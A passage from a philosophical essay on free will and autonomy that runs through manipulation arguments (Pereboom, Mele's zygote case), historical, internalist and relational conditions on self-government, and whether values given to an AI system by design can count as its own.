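3. He is therefore not responsible in the fourth case, and neither is anyone else in a deterministic world.

Hard-line compatibilists reject the first premise. Some argue backwards from the fourth case, saying that if Plum's responsibility is an open question there, it should also be open in the first. Soft-line compatibilists reject the second premise and look for a relevant difference between two of the cases. The best candidates seem to be the first and second, because the button in the first interferes with an adult who can already reason for himself, while Plum in the second is manipulated as a newborn, before he has that ability.

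Incompatibilists accept both premises but disagree about what the conclusion means for us. Some, called libertarians, think we have free will because the past does not determine all our choices. Pereboom doubts that we have the kind of free will that would make anyone deserve blame, even if determinism is false.

Mele's zygote argument removes the interference altogether. Diana, a goddess in a deterministic world, assembles a fertilised egg in a woman called Mary. She has calculated that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will perform a certain action thirty years later. Ernie grows up normally, becomes thoughtful and self-controlled, and performs the action because he judges it best. The argument is:

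1. Ernie is not responsible for his action, because of how Diana produced the egg.
2. As far as responsibility is concerned, Ernie's origin does not differ significantly from that of any other person in a deterministic world.
3. Nobody in a deterministic world is therefore responsible for anything.

Compatibilists usually reject the first premise, but some reject the second because they think Diana's intentions matter. Incompatibilists accept both, and Mele is neutral on whether compatibilism is true.

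The first premise seems less convincing here than in Pereboom's argument. Diana does nothing to Ernie after he exists, and his life would have been exactly the same if the same egg had formed by chance. She may share responsibility for what he does, but this need not reduce his own. Frankfurt compares a similar case to a lamp with two switches, either of which can turn it on. If two people flick the switches at the same moment, each is fully but not solely responsible for the light.

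### The same present with a different past

The problem that Ann and Beth raise applies to any definition on which a system's autonomy depends only on its self-model M, its valuation V and its policy π. Such a definition is a function A(M, V, π), so it must give the same result for any two systems with the same M, V and π, whatever their histories and however complicated A is.

Ann and Beth are not quite such a pair, because they have different memories and therefore different self-models. A better example is Ann and an exact copy of her that neuroscientists put together this morning, with false memories of growing up. Here, "policy" has to mean the rule for how each of them will respond from now on, because a full policy takes the past as an input. A could require an agent to remember choosing her values, but the copy "remembers" this too.

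This doesn't prove that history matters, because the same reasoning applies to any property. Two identical kettles boil water equally well even if they come from different factories, but one of two identical banknotes can be a forgery, because a genuine note has to come from the right printer. People who disagree about the copy of Ann disagree about whether autonomy depends on history, as being genuine money does, or only on present features, as the ability to boil water does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls theories based only on a person's internal features internalist and contrasts them with externalist ones.

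### Denying that history matters

Frankfurt, an internalist, thinks our responsibility for our characters depends on whether we take responsibility for them now, by identifying with some of our attitudes and rejecting others. Aristotle thought it depended on how far we had helped to form them. Frankfurt accepts that causes outside our control, or even chance, could give someone a free will. He has also said that if a manipulator gives a person a whole new character, she is responsible for what she then does.

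Cyr (2018), in *Carving a Life from Legacy*, defends this view by considering how a person's freedom begins. If people had to control how their characters formed before they could act freely, they would have needed an earlier character to exercise that control, and they would have had to control how that one formed too, and so on. Nobody's past is long enough for this, so our first free actions must come from characters we did not choose.

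Cyr's main illustration is Greg Egan's story "Reasons to Be Cheerful", in which surgeons repair the damaged brain of a man named Mark with a network based on the brains of 4,000 dead men. Mark can adjust his own tastes with an imaginary slider, and he chooses to fall in love with a woman he meets in a bookshop. He worries that the choice is not really his. Later he reflects that his parents and millions of ancestors are in his head too, and wonders what difference 4,000 more can make.

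Cyr also discusses a version of Mele's case in which Beth is exceptionally kind until psychologists replace her values overnight with those of a cruel man called Chuck. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour, fully endorses the desire, and kills him. Cyr accepts that Beth acts freely, but thinks she is less free than someone who has not been manipulated, because she had less control over what she became.

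This concession seems right. Chuck deliberately trained himself to be wholehearted about his cruelty. If he and Beth now have the same psychology but she is less free, then history affects how free they are, even if both are free enough to be responsible. The concession would then also mean that no function of M, V and π could measure their degree of freedom.

### Adding a historical condition

Under John Christman's historical condition, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted had she attended to it. Her ability to reflect must also have been unimpaired, and she must not be deceiving herself.

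The old Beth would certainly have resisted the dean's plan, but the new Beth might be grateful for it. Christman's condition therefore gives different results depending on which Beth reflects. If the new Beth does, endorsement is again too easy to get.

Mele's condition avoids this problem because it does not depend on anyone's approval. Roughly, a person's values are not her own if they arose in a way that bypassed her ability to assess and change her values, she did not arrange this herself, and she cannot get rid of them. The dean's procedure bypasses this ability. A colleague who persuades Beth to work harder does not, because she can examine his arguments. If a smoker pays a hypnotist to remove her craving, the condition does not count the resulting change against her either, because she arranged the treatment.

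Bypassing can happen without anyone intending it. *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing* considers cases in which something other than an agent causes the same change. If a faulty brain scanner had given Beth her new values, she would seem no more self-governing than if the dean had ordered the change. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* contrasts views on which bypassing undermines self-governance with views on which the manipulator's involvement does. The scanner case supports the bypassing views, although the dean, unlike the scanner, also wrongs Beth.

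A harder test is a being created fully formed, like the copy of Ann, which philosophers call an instant agent. The copy passes Mele's condition because she had no earlier abilities for anyone to bypass. She would fail a condition that required a certain kind of past, such as having gradually taken responsibility for her values. But a young child doesn't have such a past either, so requiring one also makes it hard to explain how an ordinary person's responsibility begins. Mele connects this problem with the problem of instant agents.

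Suppose the neuroscientists destroy Beth's mind completely and build a new person in her body with Ann's values. Under Mele's condition, the new person counts as autonomous because she had no earlier values or abilities. If enough of Beth had remained for her to survive the procedure, she would not count as autonomous, even though she would have the same values and might make the same choices. The condition may therefore reflect the wrong done to the old Beth more than how well the resulting person governs herself.

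A defender of the condition could compare Beth to a country after a coup. The new government may run the country as efficiently as the old one, but it lacks authority because of how it took power. In a newly founded country, a similar government would have overthrown nobody. This comparison explains the different verdicts only if self-government requires legitimate authority as well as effective control.

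### Adding social conditions

Relational accounts make autonomy depend partly on a person's relationships with others and do not require her to be independent. Prunkl, in *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the ‘autonomy’ of AI*, points out that almost no one would be autonomous if autonomy meant independence. In her example, Sarah is busy and asks her friend John to choose and buy her groceries, which hardly means she has given up her autonomy. Prunkl thinks the important question is whether such dependence is legitimate and morally defensible.

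Some relational accounts also require real options and freedom from domination. A slave might endorse a life of obedience to his master as wholeheartedly as a monk endorses obedience to his abbot. Only the monk can leave, so a relational account can call only him autonomous. The requirement also helps with people who have learned to want only what they can get, like the fox in the fable who decides that he never wanted the grapes he cannot reach. Such people may lack autonomy even if they have no inner conflict and nobody has manipulated them.

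However, conditions on present relationships do not separate Ann from Beth. They have the same dean and colleagues, and both are free to resign. If the dean keeps his equipment and adjusts Beth's values whenever she slows down, a relational account can explain why she does not govern herself. But if he destroys the equipment after using it once, her present relationships are no worse than Ann's. To tell them apart, the account would have to consider how Beth acquired her values, which is a historical condition.

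Relational accounts also make autonomy partly a moral question. Two observers could fully agree on what a system does, how it works and who controls it, and still disagree about whether that control is legitimate.

### Evolution, upbringing and design

In *Autonomy*, Michael Wheeler asks what an artificial system would need to generate its own goals. He starts from three aspects of control that Margaret Boden proposed. One is how far the system's own experience has shaped its behaviour. For example, two robots that start with the same program can later respond differently to the same situation because they have learned from different events.

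Another aspect is how far the mechanisms behind the behaviour organise themselves. In a well-known simulation, virtual birds form a flock although each follows just three rules about the birds nearby, and no program directs the flock as a whole. The last aspect is how far the system can reflect on its own mechanisms and change them. Each aspect comes in degrees, so a system can have more of one than of another.

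Wheeler argues that full autonomy also requires a system to arrive at its own plan for its life and revise it in light of experience. He admits it is difficult to say what makes such a plan the system's own. He suggests the more manageable question of whether the system can add new beliefs, desires and values to those that govern it when the evidence supports them. Bayesian inference, a standard method for updating beliefs, might provide a mechanism.

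Evidence guides the revision of beliefs better than the revision of values. Rain on the window is evidence that it is raining, but being bored by chess is evidence against the value of chess only for someone who already thinks boredom is bad. Revising values therefore requires an existing value or learning rule, and a system cannot have chosen its first one. Its "self-generated" goals can at most be those it develops through its own learning and reflection, from a starting point that something else provided.

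Evolution, upbringing and design can all provide that starting point. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil distinguish systems that merely keep going by themselves from those whose actions are authentic, meaning that they reflect what the individual has learned. A robotic laboratory that designs and runs its own experiments is self-driven, but people still prescribe what it does. A single-celled organism reacts to light as others of its kind do, regardless of its individual history. By this standard, values that come directly from evolution or design are not authentic. Upbringing is different because it works through the individual's experience, although indoctrination does too.

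With design and upbringing, unlike evolution, somebody usually intends the result. The faulty scanner case suggests that this difference matters less than it seems, since an accidental change can undermine self-government as much as a planned one. Cyr similarly concludes that, on an internalist view like Frankfurt's, an AI system with the right psychological structure would not be less free just because someone had programmed it.

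The more important differences seem to be how far the source of a system's values leaves the system able to revise them, and whether the source continues to control them. Natural selection cannot change what a living lizard wants. Parents can influence a child for years, but they usually lose this power as she grows up, whereas a developer may be able to retrain an AI system whenever its values change. These differences do not always match the distinction between people and machines. Parents can keep a child from hearing any opinion but their own, and an engineer could build a robot that can question its goals, and then stop controlling its values.
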